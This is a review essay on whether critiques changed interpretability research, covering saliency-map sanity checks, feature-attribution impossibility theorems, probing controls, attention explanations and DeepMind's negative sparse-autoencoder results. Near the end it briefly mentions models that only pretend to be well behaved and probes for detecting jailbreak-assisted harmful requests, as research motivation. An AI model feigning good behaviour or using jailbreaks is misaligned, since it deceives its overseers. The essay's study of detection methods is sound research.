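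The proposal did well. Schaeffer and colleagues published it in the NeurIPS 2025 track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results. NeurIPS accepted 40 of the 496 papers it fully considered for that track, about 8%. It also featured the proposal in a panel, *Strengthening the AI Research Ecosystem* (2025), with two other position papers about problems in research.

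### Reviewing that continues after publication

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue that conferences are too slow and too formal for much of the useful criticism in mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out the algorithms inside a network. Their main example is two peer-reviewed papers, from 2023 and 2024, that gave contradictory accounts of how networks perform the group operations they have learned (for instance, combining two reorderings of a list into one). A third paper, in 2025, found that both were partly right, but that their experimental methods had made the results impossible to compare.

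Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where people could review work at any time and post results too small for a paper, such as a failed replication or a correction to one experiment. Some of this already happens on forums, Discord and Twitter, but the posts are scattered and easy to lose. The platform would also have pages where researchers debate proposed testing guidelines and attach experiments for or against them. Software would record which assumptions each claim depends on. If someone showed that one of them was false, the software would mark the claim as doubtful and alert the people following it.

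Lan and colleagues think that checking other people's work brings researchers little prestige, so their platform would give researchers a public record of their reviews, replications and corrections. They compare this to the profiles that programmers build on GitHub and Stack Overflow. The record would help only if employers and hiring committees took it seriously, which the platform can't ensure. The platform has no users yet, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the idea depends on active participation.

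Lan and colleagues also respond to the objection that if a technique for steering a model works, there is no need to audit the explanation behind it. They reply that someone still has to define what working well means and test it under realistic conditions. They answer the worry that standards would stifle a young field by saying that the guidelines should be minimal and easy to revise. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigor, as happened with the five warning signs for defenses.

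The group-operations example is weaker support for the platform than it seems. The contradiction was real and took time to resolve, but an ordinary research paper resolved it. A platform might have revealed the disagreement sooner, but someone would still have had to do the difficult work of reconciling the two accounts.

### What NeurIPS changed in 2026

NeurIPS has not created the track that Schaeffer and colleagues proposed, but it has moved in that direction. For 2026, it asked main-track authors to choose a contribution type, and one option was "Negative Results" (NeurIPS, 2026).

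The NeurIPS reviewing guidelines require these papers to analyze why an experiment failed, not just report that it did. The result must also contradict a popular belief and change how researchers approach an important question. The papers don't have to offer a solution, though, which would have helped Adebayo and colleagues with the reviewer who wanted them to recommend a saliency method.

The requirement of surprise favors the first paper to report a weakness. One of the 2018 reviewers called the conclusion of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* surprising, so the paper would probably have qualified. A paper that finds the same weakness in a tenth explanation method might not, even if people still use that method. NeurIPS's two examples also challenge general beliefs, not a particular published method. One proves that several definitions of fairness can't all be satisfied at once, and the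 other shows that the usual theory of why models work on new data doesn't explain neural networks.

The other change gives reproducibility studies an official track. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge began at ICLR in 2018 as an invitation to repeat published experiments. It later ran alongside other conferences and held its first standalone conference at Princeton in 2025. *MLRC 2026* (2026), NeurIPS's announcement of the new track, acknowledges that the field's usual emphasis on novelty doesn't reward this work well, and says that a careful failure to reproduce a result is as valuable as a confirmation.

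At ICML and NeurIPS in 2020, an earlier workshop series called ML Retrospectives invited researchers to correct mistakes in their own papers and point out bad practices in their fields.

NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) describes the new track as an experiment. NeurIPS considers only papers that TMLR has already accepted, and doesn't include them in its proceedings. It selected 16 papers for the first year, compared with thousands in the main track. The call covers studies of work published at leading conferences and journals since 2025, which excludes new tests of the original papers on guided backpropagation or attention heat maps, and probably tests of SAE results that a company published only on its own website.

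## Why is a wrong explanation harder to prove than a broken defense?

Refuting an explanation takes far more argument than breaking a defense. Every team that replied to Tramèr and colleagues accepted that its defense had failed, but researchers still disagree about Jain and Wallace's conclusion on attention. Much of this difference comes from what the original papers claimed.

Suppose a defense paper claims 90% accuracy on 1,000 test images as long as no pixel changes by more than 8/255. If f gives the classifier's label, then at least 900 images x, with correct labels y, must satisfy

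f(x + δ) = y for every δ with max |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255

A critic can disprove this for one image by finding a single permitted δ that changes the label, and 101 such images disprove the 90% claim. Anyone can check the result by measuring the largest pixel change and running the classifier. It doesn't matter how the critic found the images, and nobody has to agree on why the defense failed.

Suppose a saliency map for "The plot drags, but the acting is superb" puts most of its weight on "superb". A critic deletes the word, and the network's score stays at 0.9. The map's defenders can reply that the deletion left an ungrammatical sentence, or that the network had another sufficient reason for its answer. They could also say that the map is meant to show the effect of tiny changes, not of deleting a word. The experiment can't rule out any of these replies.

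Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, attribute the difficulty to how mathematical results are put into words. A gradient map is always correct about the gradient, but reading its values as "importance" is a further claim that needs evidence. They also explain how common tests can reject a correct explanation. If a model answers yes when either of two inputs is present, removing one while both are present changes nothing, so a removal test scores whichever input is removed first as useless. Tests that retrain the model without a feature have a similar flaw. If the original model used only x₁ and the retrained one does just as well with x₂, the result wrongly suggests that x₁ never mattered.

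### Planting a flaw

Researchers can avoid some of this by building a model whose outputs they can already explain. An early attempt, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), used images and models in which some features were known to matter more than others. Some methods were more likely than others to highlight features that mattered little.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted several kinds of bug. For one, they pasted every bird in the training data onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network could tell empty skies from empty forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. Adebayo and colleagues then used the similarity measure SSIM to compare the maps from 15 methods with two versions of the correct map.

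The ideal standard put all the importance on the background. Thirteen methods scored 0.44–0.70 against it, and the other two scored below 0.08. The relaxed standard multiplied the ideal one by the method's own map of the background without the animal, and every method scored 0.78–0.98 against it. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods can reveal this kind of shortcut. But the relaxed standard is generous because it is partly made from the output of the method being tested. The two methods that did worst against the ideal standard did best against the relaxed one, and one of them went from 0.075 to 0.98.

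The maps were less useful for finding mislabeled training images. The researchers flipped 10% of the labels and compared each mislabeled image's map with the map from a network that had learned the correct label. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the two maps was 0.73–0.99, so a person looking at them would probably not notice a difference.

They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers, and to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each one. With gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both. For the other bugs, participants mostly ignored the maps and rejected models that gave wrong answers. These results may not apply to harder tasks, since the participants may have recognized the breeds themselves.

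Zhou and colleagues found a problem with how the experiment decided which explanations were correct. They trained a model on the same bird-and-dog data, and it was highly accurate on the animals alone, the backgrounds alone, and both together. This shows that the network could use the background, but not that it used only the background, so a map that also highlighted the bird might have been correct.

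Their remedy was to make the original content of the images useless. They took photographs of two similar bird species and kept or flipped each label at random. If r is the probability of keeping a label, a model that relies on the birds can expect an accuracy of at most

p* = max(r, 1 − r)

which is 0.5 when r = 0.5. Then they altered the images that now had one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region. A model that reaches 95% accuracy must be using the alteration. If sᵢ is a map's score for pixel i, the share of the map that falls in the altered region F is

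(Σ |sᵢ| over pixels in F) / (Σ |sᵢ| over all pixels)

and for a correct map it should be close to 1.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks this way, and about 70 passed 95% accuracy. None of the five methods they tested consistently came close to 1. The best was SHAP, which estimates a feature's contribution by averaging its effect over many combinations of the other features. It put 69% of its weight in regions that covered 40% of the image on average, and a random map would have put about 40% there. This is much stronger evidence against them than the bird-and-dog experiment, because a defender of the methods can't say that the network had other good reasons for its answers.

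### Flaws that nobody is looking for

The researchers in these experiments knew where to look, but an engineer checking a new medical model usually doesn't. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this harder case on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They tied one class in each dataset to a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for instance, a hospital tag marked the children who had not reached puberty.

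To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images that the network had put in other classes. They counted the network as relying on the signal if more than 85% of those images switched to the class tied to it, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for any of the signals.

When the researchers knew which signal to look for, saliency maps could reveal that a network relied on a tag or stripes, but they did worse with blur. The maps also wrongly suggested that normal networks relied on the signal. When the researchers looked only at images without the signal, as an engineer unaware of it would, no method conclusively distinguished the networks that relied on it from normal ones.

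A study with 200 people gave similar results. Participants saw saliency maps, lists of influential training images, scores from TCAV (a method that measures how much a class depends on a concept the user chooses), or no explanation. Some heard beforehand about possible shortcuts. None of the explanations helped people detect a shortcut unless they had been warned, and even then only TCAV helped, and only for visible signals.

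This result counts against using these methods to find unknown flaws, but it doesn't prove that the maps were wrong. A saliency map explains a network's answer for a single image. If an X-ray has no tag, there is no tag to highlight, so two networks that differ only in how they treat tags may correctly get similar maps. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) introduced another way to measure how well explanations help detect unknown shortcuts, meant to be comparable across all types of explanation, and reached the milder conclusion that some methods may be effective.

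Claims about explanations are nearly as easy to refute as claims about defenses when researchers plant the flaw themselves. For example, they can test the claim that a method will reveal a watermark in a certain kind of network. But *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warned that a method that succeeds on planted flaws may not succeed on flaws that arise by accident.

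### What the impossibility theorem proves

A proof could rule out a method for many models at once. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) gave such a proof for a large family of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients.

The theorem concerns someone who wants to know how a model would respond if one feature of an input changed, and who sees only that feature's importance score. For example, a rejected loan applicant might ask whether a higher income would help. The scoring method must be complete, meaning that the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on a baseline. It must also be linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

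An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Two models use only income, and the baseline is an income of zero:

| Income | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of approval, model A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Chance of approval, model B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

For an applicant with an income of 5, completeness forces the score to be 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 in both models. Earning more helps under model A and hurts under model B, but the applicant can't tell from the score which model the bank uses. The score depends on the difference between the applicant and the baseline, whereas the question is about the slope near the applicant. Having other features doesn't solve this problem, because a model may ignore them.

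Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs exist for every input and every pair of local behaviors that someone might want to distinguish. The model class has to be rich enough to contain functions with a few bends, which ordinary neural networks are, and the baseline must include values outside the neighborhood in question. Under these conditions, any rule for reading the scores satisfies

true positive rate + true negative rate ≤ 1

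Each rate is the worst case over all models that behave in the specified way. Guessing by coin toss gives two rates of 0.5, which sum to 1, and no rule can guarantee a higher sum.

The guarantee has to cover every model in the class, including ones that no training run would produce, so the theorem leaves open how well SHAP works on typical networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested how well each method showed whether a feature should go up or down to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The image result matters less than it seems, because the test changed one pixel at a time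 and few people want to know what a single pixel does.

The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, which aren't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a gradient answers the sensitivity question if the change to the feature is small enough. For larger changes, they recommend changing the feature and running the model many times. If the model's output can't change too quickly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect dependence on a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

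*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) criticizes these results as purely negative, but that overlooks the proof about repeated runs. It adds its own impossibility result for much simpler functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones.

Once someone has stated a question precisely enough to check an explanation, they may be able to answer it directly by running the model. Zhou and colleagues make the same point about known watermarks, which a researcher can test by comparing images with and without them. Explanations would be most valuable for flaws that nobody has thought of, but the 2022 experiments found them least effective for those flaws.

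### Stating what would count as failure

Some researchers blame much of the difficulty on how their colleagues phrase their findings. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, a 2020 workshop paper, Morcos and Leavitt argued that the field relied too much on intuition and attractive pictures, and that authors should say in advance what result would prove them wrong.

They illustrate this by improving a claim about neurons that respond to particular features. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" is untestable because nobody can say what would contradict it. Predicting that such neurons exist is better, but finding a few wouldn't show that the network needs them. A stronger version predicts that disabling neurons that respond to curves will lower accuracy on round objects, and that the drop will be larger for more selective neurons. It also includes a rival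 hypothesis, that the network represents curves in directions spread across many neurons, and predicts that removing those directions would do more damage than disabling individual neurons.

Some claims that a network relies on selective neurons have failed when tested. A well-known paper found a neuron in a language model that tracked sentiment, but when other researchers later disabled it, the model detected sentiment almost as well as before. Morcos and Leavitt penalized image networks during training for having neurons that respond selectively to one class. The networks worked about as well and sometimes better, so this selectivity was largely unnecessary.

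*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends statistical tests against explicit alternatives. In one experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's activations. The word vectors at the model's input already explained about 45% of the variation, far more than chance. After passing through layers with random weights, they still explained about 38%. The trained layers eventually did significantly better than the random ones, so the model did learn something about geography, but comparing it only with chance would have greatly overstated how much. Twenty random networks are enough for such a test to reach a p-value below 0.05.

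Beating a random network doesn't show which explanation is right. Suppose two internal units, A and B, both copy an input X that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Someone who switches off B finds that A alone reproduces the output, and concludes that A is the mechanism. Someone who switches off A reaches the same conclusion about B. Both experiments are sound, and the two explanations are equally simple, so preferring the simpler one doesn't help. Forcing A to 1 does help, because the output is then always 1, whereas if B alone were the mechanism, it would be 0 when X is 0. In a large network, though, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the competing explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore asks researchers to report all the explanations that fit, not just the one their method returned.

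Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied methods that search a language model for a circuit, a small set of connections responsible for one behavior. They reran the search on resampled data and with different settings, for three tasks and three models. Small changes often produced very different circuits, so if a critic's rerun finds another circuit, it may be unclear whether the original was wrong or both are among several that fit.

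Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, propose three standards. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning that a targeted test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible across runs and small changes to the data. It should also predict how the model will behave on new inputs. They grade four families of methods:

| | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
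|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that experts have named, such as signs of arthritis, then bases its answer on them. An expert can correct a concept and see whether the answer changes, which probably explains the "yes" for these models. Lee and colleagues describe a case that fits the "no" for sparse autoencoders. A feature for refusing requests, found using chat data, failed to carry over to ordinary web text.

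The table's grades are closer to opinion than measurement, since the paper gives no procedure for assigning them. The table also grades methods, but only claims can be falsifiable. As an explanation, "the model attends to this word" is too vague to refute, but Jain and Wallace found and tested a version that could be refuted.

### When strict standards get in the way

Some advocates of stricter standards accept that those standards don't suit all research. Morcos and Leavitt call intuition an indispensable first step, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work meant to suggest hypotheses. Someone who has no idea how a network recognizes birds has to start by looking at something, and requiring a null model for every picture would discourage that. The exemption is sensible as long as authors say whether their work is exploratory, because otherwise a picture meant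 only to suggest a hypothesis can end up being used as evidence, for example in a hospital.

An explanation can also be useful without being fully correct. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which sparse autoencoders for code improved a language model's work with regular expressions (patterns for searching text). They also cite concept bottleneck models that read knee X-rays much better after experts corrected the concepts. If the aim is a better model, the improvement is what matters, and anyone can measure it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that tests of usefulness need controls too. If adjusting a random direction improves the model as much as adjusting a labeled feature, the improvement is weak support for the label.

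The bird-and-dog experiment had an exact answer key, but Zhou and colleagues gave good reasons to think it was incorrect. They also point out a subtler way an answer key can be wrong. Suppose images of one class have a watermark at the top and images of the other have one at the bottom. A network can recognize the second class by the empty space at the top, but a test that accepts only the bottom watermark would reject a map that correctly highlights that space.

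Research on defenses has the same weakness. A limit on pixel changes makes a claim of robustness easy to refute, but a classifier that withstands every permitted change may still fail when someone rotates the photograph.

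## Did researchers change how they test explanations?

If the critiques changed practice, researchers should now run the tests that critics proposed, make less use of methods that failed those tests, and claim less for the methods they keep. Any of these changes could also have unrelated causes, so the best evidence comes from authors who name a critique as their reason.

### Counts from 2014 to 2020

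*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) examined papers from twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of the 312 papers that introduced a new explanation method, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples that looked reasonable. Quantitative tests appeared in 58% and user studies in 22%, and some papers had both.

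Nauta and colleagues found that from 2016 to 2020, the share of papers with quantitative tests rose slightly, the share with only anecdotal evidence fell, and the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. They describe a gradual trend and mention no jump after *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* came out in late 2018, but their review stops in 2020, so it could include only the earliest responses. They also found 49 papers that applied or evaluated existing methods without introducing a new one. Their number increased substantially in 2019 and again in 2020, which fits a growing interest in testing, but the whole field was growing too.

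Older reviews found much less evaluation. One from 2018 found that 5% of papers evaluated and quantified their method, and another found some evaluation beyond toy examples in 21% of 190 studies from 1990 to 2017. The reviews used different definitions, and Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of conferences may have raised their figure.

A quantitative test is not necessarily a test of faithfulness. One of the two properties that papers measured most often was coherence, meaning agreement with what people already believe. For a film review, that could mean counting how many of the highlighted words a person had also underlined. This puts a number on plausibility, which is what the critics had warned against relying on. The review's lists of papers for each kind of test, drawn from 361 papers in all, show how rare the randomization tests were:

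| Test | Papers |
|---|---|
| Compare the explanation with one that domain knowledge suggests | 62 |
| Delete or add features step by step and watch the output | 31 |
| Use artificial data in which the relevant features are known | 18 |
| Randomize the model's weights | 5 |
| Randomize the training labels | 3 |

Many of the 361 papers came out before anyone had proposed the randomization tests, and others used explanations, such as lists of rules, that the tests don't suit. Even so, very few researchers at these conferences had adopted the tests by 2020.

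### Do researchers test explanations on people?

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure for user studies in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the database Scopus. Only 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested tests with people, and 128 of those (0.7% of the total) had run one.

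The true share is probably much higher. The search looked for a word like "user" or "human" just before a word like "evaluation", "test" or "interview", so it would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues point out that even if the search missed nine in ten such papers, the share would be only 7%. But Nauta and colleagues, who classified the papers themselves, found a share of 22%, about thirty times what the search found. The papers they reviewed came from leading conferences, where user studies may be more common, so the share for the whole field could lie in between.

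Neither figure is good evidence of whether researchers listened to the critics of saliency maps, attention and probes. Those critics mostly wanted tests of faithfulness, which don't require human participants because people can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation.

The study by Suh and colleagues includes a small test of whether citing a critique goes with changed behavior. In 2017, Miller and colleagues criticized explainability researchers for neglecting social science and tests with people. Eleven of the 253 papers cited this critique, and six of the eleven ran a human study, almost exactly the rate among all the relevant papers (54%). Eleven papers are too few to settle whether citing the critique is linked to more human studies.

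### Passing the randomization test

Some researchers who introduce new saliency methods run the test that Adebayo and colleagues proposed, and cite their work as the reason. In an appendix, *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) reports randomizing all the weights of a small network trained on artificial images. The maps from every method in the comparison degraded completely, so every method passed.

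Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, did the same for a method that scores wavelets instead of pixels. Wavelets are small patterns of different sizes and positions that add up to the image, so the method can show whether a network relied on fine texture or on coarse outlines. They randomized more and more layers of ResNet-18 and compared the resulting maps with the originals for 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The rank correlation fell significantly, but less for the version based on integrated gradients. They attributed this smaller drop to the tendency of even random networks to favor coarse patterns. They concluded only that their method is sensitive to the model's weights, which is all the test can show.

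In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) reported that the maps produced after randomization had correlations below 0.5 with the originals. They took this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but passing the test doesn't establish that. Their better evidence comes from another test, which starts with a blank image and adds the highest-scoring regions first. If the map is right, the network's confidence should rise quickly. On ImageNet their maps scored 0.57 out of 1, compared with 0.49 for GradCAM and 0.40 for attention rollout on the same network.

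Researchers have also applied the test to new kinds of model. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) used it on networks that draw boxes around objects and name them, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*. They tested guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and a noise-averaged version of each on three detectors, using 15 images. They scored the maps on six visual criteria, such as whether a map from the randomized network looked like the output of an edge detector.

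The scores depended more on the detector than on the explanation method. On EfficientDet-D0, all four methods scored 7. On Faster R-CNN, an older detector, both versions of guided backpropagation scored 1 and both versions of integrated gradients scored 5. Padmanabhan and colleagues concluded that every method passes, although they wrote in some captions that Faster R-CNN fails.

The four papers measured success in different ways:

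| Paper | How the researchers compared the maps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* | By eye, on example images | All methods pass |
| Padmanabhan and colleagues | SSIM and six visual criteria | All methods pass, with scores from 1 to 7 |
| Jeanneret and colleagues | Two correlations, ignoring signs | Pass |
| Kasmi and colleagues | Rank correlation | Pass |

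Padmanabhan and colleagues stated a rule for passing, but it was lenient, since a method needed a point on only one of the six criteria. The other three papers judged the change in the maps without a stated cutoff. A developer whose new method failed would probably fix it or drop it before publishing, so the published record would contain mostly passes even if the test was usefully catching bad methods. Readers therefore learn little from a reported pass, especially since nearly every method's maps change at least somewhat when all the weights are random. AutoAttack, the standard test for adversarial defenses, gives a robust accuracy that readers can compare across defenses, whereas these papers mostly report that their own method is good enough.

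In 2022, Binder and colleagues complained that researchers often overestimated the randomization test and treated it as the sole criterion for choosing or discarding a method. Their complaint suggests that the test had considerable influence, but they didn't count how often this happened, and several of them had helped invent a method that did badly on the test. Judging by the five papers in the earlier review, the test probably wasn't a general requirement by 2020. The four later examples show that it has become familiar in saliency papers, but they are too few to show that most new methods are tested with it.

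### Did the failed methods disappear?

Guided backpropagation did worst in 2018, yet Padmanabhan and colleagues made it one of their two basic methods five years later. They knew of the 2018 result and also cited Yona and Greenfeld, whose redesigned tasks the method had passed.

The two saliency papers from 2025 compare their maps with GradCAM and other methods but not with guided backpropagation. That fits a decline in its use, though two papers are weak evidence, and any decline could be due to changes in networks rather than to criticism. Guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, units that turn negative values into zero. EfficientDet-D0 has none, and Padmanabhan and colleagues found that guided backpropagation worked like an ordinary gradient there, so its high score on that detector doesn't show that the criticism was wrong. Many transformers also use smoother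 functions in place of ReLUs.

Researchers can also overstate a critique when they repeat it, just as they can overstate claims about the methods it criticizes. Wang and colleagues, in their 2024 review, repeat the warning that guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM are independent of the model's parameters and training data. By then, researchers had found a bug in the original code and shown that guided backpropagation does respond to the early layers.

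### Software for testing explanations

Software makes a test easy to run, and some of it now includes randomization. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) describes Quantus, a library with 27 metrics for saliency methods in six groups, including randomization. Anna Hedström, who later tried to repair the randomization test, led the work on Quantus. A 2024 study of explanations in climate science also included randomization among its five groups of metrics, so the idea has reached at least one applied field.

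Other collections leave the randomization test out of their main categories. LATEC, a computer vision benchmark, sorts its 20 metrics into faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Kasmi and colleagues used LATEC to compare explanation methods on three-dimensional medical data, and ran their randomization test separately.

Researchers now have far more tests than they can use. A 2023 review counted 86 metrics in 17 toolkits, and Dembinsky and colleagues sorted more than 360 from the wider literature into 41 groups. Authors can therefore easily pick metrics that favor their method, even without meaning to. Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that evaluation is still inconsistent and seldom systematic, and they note that many studies still rely on a few examples.

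### A control task for reasoning steps

One recent probing paper adapted a critic's test to a new problem. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied language models that write out their reasoning before answering. They took the model's activations at each step of the reasoning and inserted them into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. If the model then gave the right answer, they labeled the activations "recovering"; if not, they labeled them "failed". They trained linear probes to predict these labels on 25 tasks.

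Hewitt and Liang had worried that a probe could memorize words. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's experiments, the more likely shortcut is position. Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting how far along the reasoning was. They therefore designed two controls. One gives each position a random label that stays the same for all questions. The other shuffles the real labels among the questions at each position. If 30 of 100 questions are labeled as recovering the answer at the tenth token, 30 still are after the shuffle, but which 30 is random.

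They measured performance with AUC, where guessing scores 0.5:

| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The probes' use of position explains only a small part of their success. Mehrafarin and Konstas also reported the results for every task, which is more informative than saying only that the probes passed. On one task, Qwen's probe scored 0.524, slightly worse than the first control.

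They then tested whether the models could use the information. For each question, they computed a direction from the recovering and failed activations and turned the model's activation toward it just before the model answered. Llama's average accuracy rose from 46% to 85%. Turning the activation toward the average of the failed activations instead lowered accuracy to 9%. The gain isn't a fair measure of how well the model could do in practice, because the researchers needed the correct answers to compute the directions. But the study combined control and intervention, as Belinkov's review had recommended.

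This one careful paper shows that researchers still found the idea useful seven years later, for models and questions that didn't exist when Hewitt and Liang wrote theirs, but it doesn't establish a norm.

### Two responses to the attention dispute

Jeanneret and colleagues cite Jain and Wallace as a reason not to rely on attention maps, and they substantially redesigned an image transformer to avoid the problem. In an ordinary transformer, every layer mixes information from different parts of the image. In theirs, attention passes information only from the parts of the image to a separate summary vector, which the network uses to choose its answer. The final score is a sum of contributions from different parts of the image, and these contributions make up the map. The redesign lowers accuracy. Their larger model gets 75.0% on ImageNet, compared with 81.1% for a standard transformer of similar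 design.

*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues, 2025) discusses the same dispute and still uses attention to explain predictions. Its model reads the facts of a legal case and predicts which laws apply. For each law, three attention heads weigh the sentences of the case description. The explanation consists of each head's highest-weighted sentence, so it has at most three sentences. Pawar and colleagues describe Jain and Wallace's argument, say that Wiegreffe and Pinter rebutted it, and add their own test.

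They removed the explanation sentences and checked whether the model still predicted the law. Then they gave it only those sentences and checked again.

| | Indian court cases | European human rights cases |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction disappears without the explanation sentences (%) | 43.0 | 12.2 |
| Prediction remains with only those sentences (%) | 70.9 | 90.2 |

Pawar and colleagues consider these results evidence that the explanations are useful. The sentences clearly contain relevant information, but in the European cases the model usually made the same prediction without them. A case description may repeat the same facts in several places, so other sentences might also have been enough. Pawar and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen sentences, although Serrano and Smith's 2019 experiments had shown how to make one. Without that comparison, readers can't tell how much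 better the attention weights are than chance.

Their design avoids one of the main objections because the model encodes each sentence separately, so the weight on a sentence applies to that sentence and not to a mixture of its neighbors. This is closer to the networks without an encoder, where attention had done fairly well in 2019. The weight still doesn't measure what the sentence contributes once the model has selected it.

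The missing baseline matters because Pawar and colleagues suggest that lawyers using the system can discard a prediction when its explanation makes no sense. If the attention weights are misleading, a lawyer could discard a correct prediction because its explanation is bad, or accept a wrong one because its explanation sounds right. Pawar and colleagues also cite a review that lists attention among the widely used ways to explain deep-learning tools in law.

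### Evidence from medicine

Adebayo and colleagues had used medical images to show why a misleading map could be dangerous, so medicine should be one of the first fields where the warnings have an effect. The available counts don't show whether they have. The reviews by Nauta and colleagues and by Dembinsky and colleagues count ways of testing explanations, not how many medical papers still use particular methods such as guided backpropagation.

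The indirect evidence is mixed. Dembinsky and colleagues say that two surveys of explainability for medical images, from 2023 and 2024, focus on the methods and give evaluation limited attention. But a 2023 review in cardiology found 27 evaluation metrics. Kasmi and colleagues cite several projects that explain three-dimensional medical scans with versions of GradCAM, which passed the 2018 test. Researchers may have chosen it for that reason, but it is also popular and easy to read, and was already used on brain scans in 2018.

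### Critiques or language models?

Large language models changed what interpretability researchers study, and some habits would have changed even without the critiques. Jain and Wallace's networks had a single attention layer, so one heat map could show all the attention weights. A large transformer has many layers with many heads each, too many to show in one heat map. If researchers now publish fewer heat maps of this kind, the new models may be the main reason.

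Today's language models can't explain the slow rise in quantitative testing from 2016 to 2020 because they came later, but growing competition for conference places could have contributed as much as the critiques did. Saliency maps for images give better evidence of the critiques' effect, because researchers still study image classifiers and introduce new maps for them. The papers from 2021 and 2025 cite Adebayo and colleagues and repeat their procedure, which is hard to attribute to anything but their critique. In probing, Mehrafarin and Konstas likewise cite Hewitt and Liang for their controls, and the move to language models gave them a reason to redesign the test rather than abandon it.

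Language models have also made it easy to get an explanation without looking inside a network. In the other half of their study, Pawar and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini and a smaller open model whether a law applied to a case and why. They had people score the answers from 0 to 2, with full marks for an explanation that was satisfactory and specific to the case. They had tested the attention-based explanations by checking whether the prediction changed when they removed the sentences. The scores for the written explanations measure whether the reasons are good, but not whether the model reached its answer because of them.

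## Did laboratories change course on sparse autoencoders?

The clearest case of negative results changing a research program is at Google DeepMind, where the interpretability team tested its own method. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, inventing new designs and releasing a large public collection called Gemma Scope. In March 2025 it announced that basic SAE research was no longer a priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained why in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a post on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong. They thought the results were a poor fit for a paper, and on a forum they didn't have to convince a referee that a negative result was worth publishing. LessWrong's moderators featured the post, partly because it reported negative results.

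### Detecting harmful requests

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against, so the team looked for a practical test. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with hard problems, such as detecting whether a model is only pretending to be well behaved, SAEs should already make something new possible.

The team compared an ordinary linear probe with an SAE probe limited to a few features, testing how well each detected users asking for help with something harmful. Some of the requests came with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse.

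The team expected the SAE probe to do better on unfamiliar prompts because a probe limited to a few meaningful features would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

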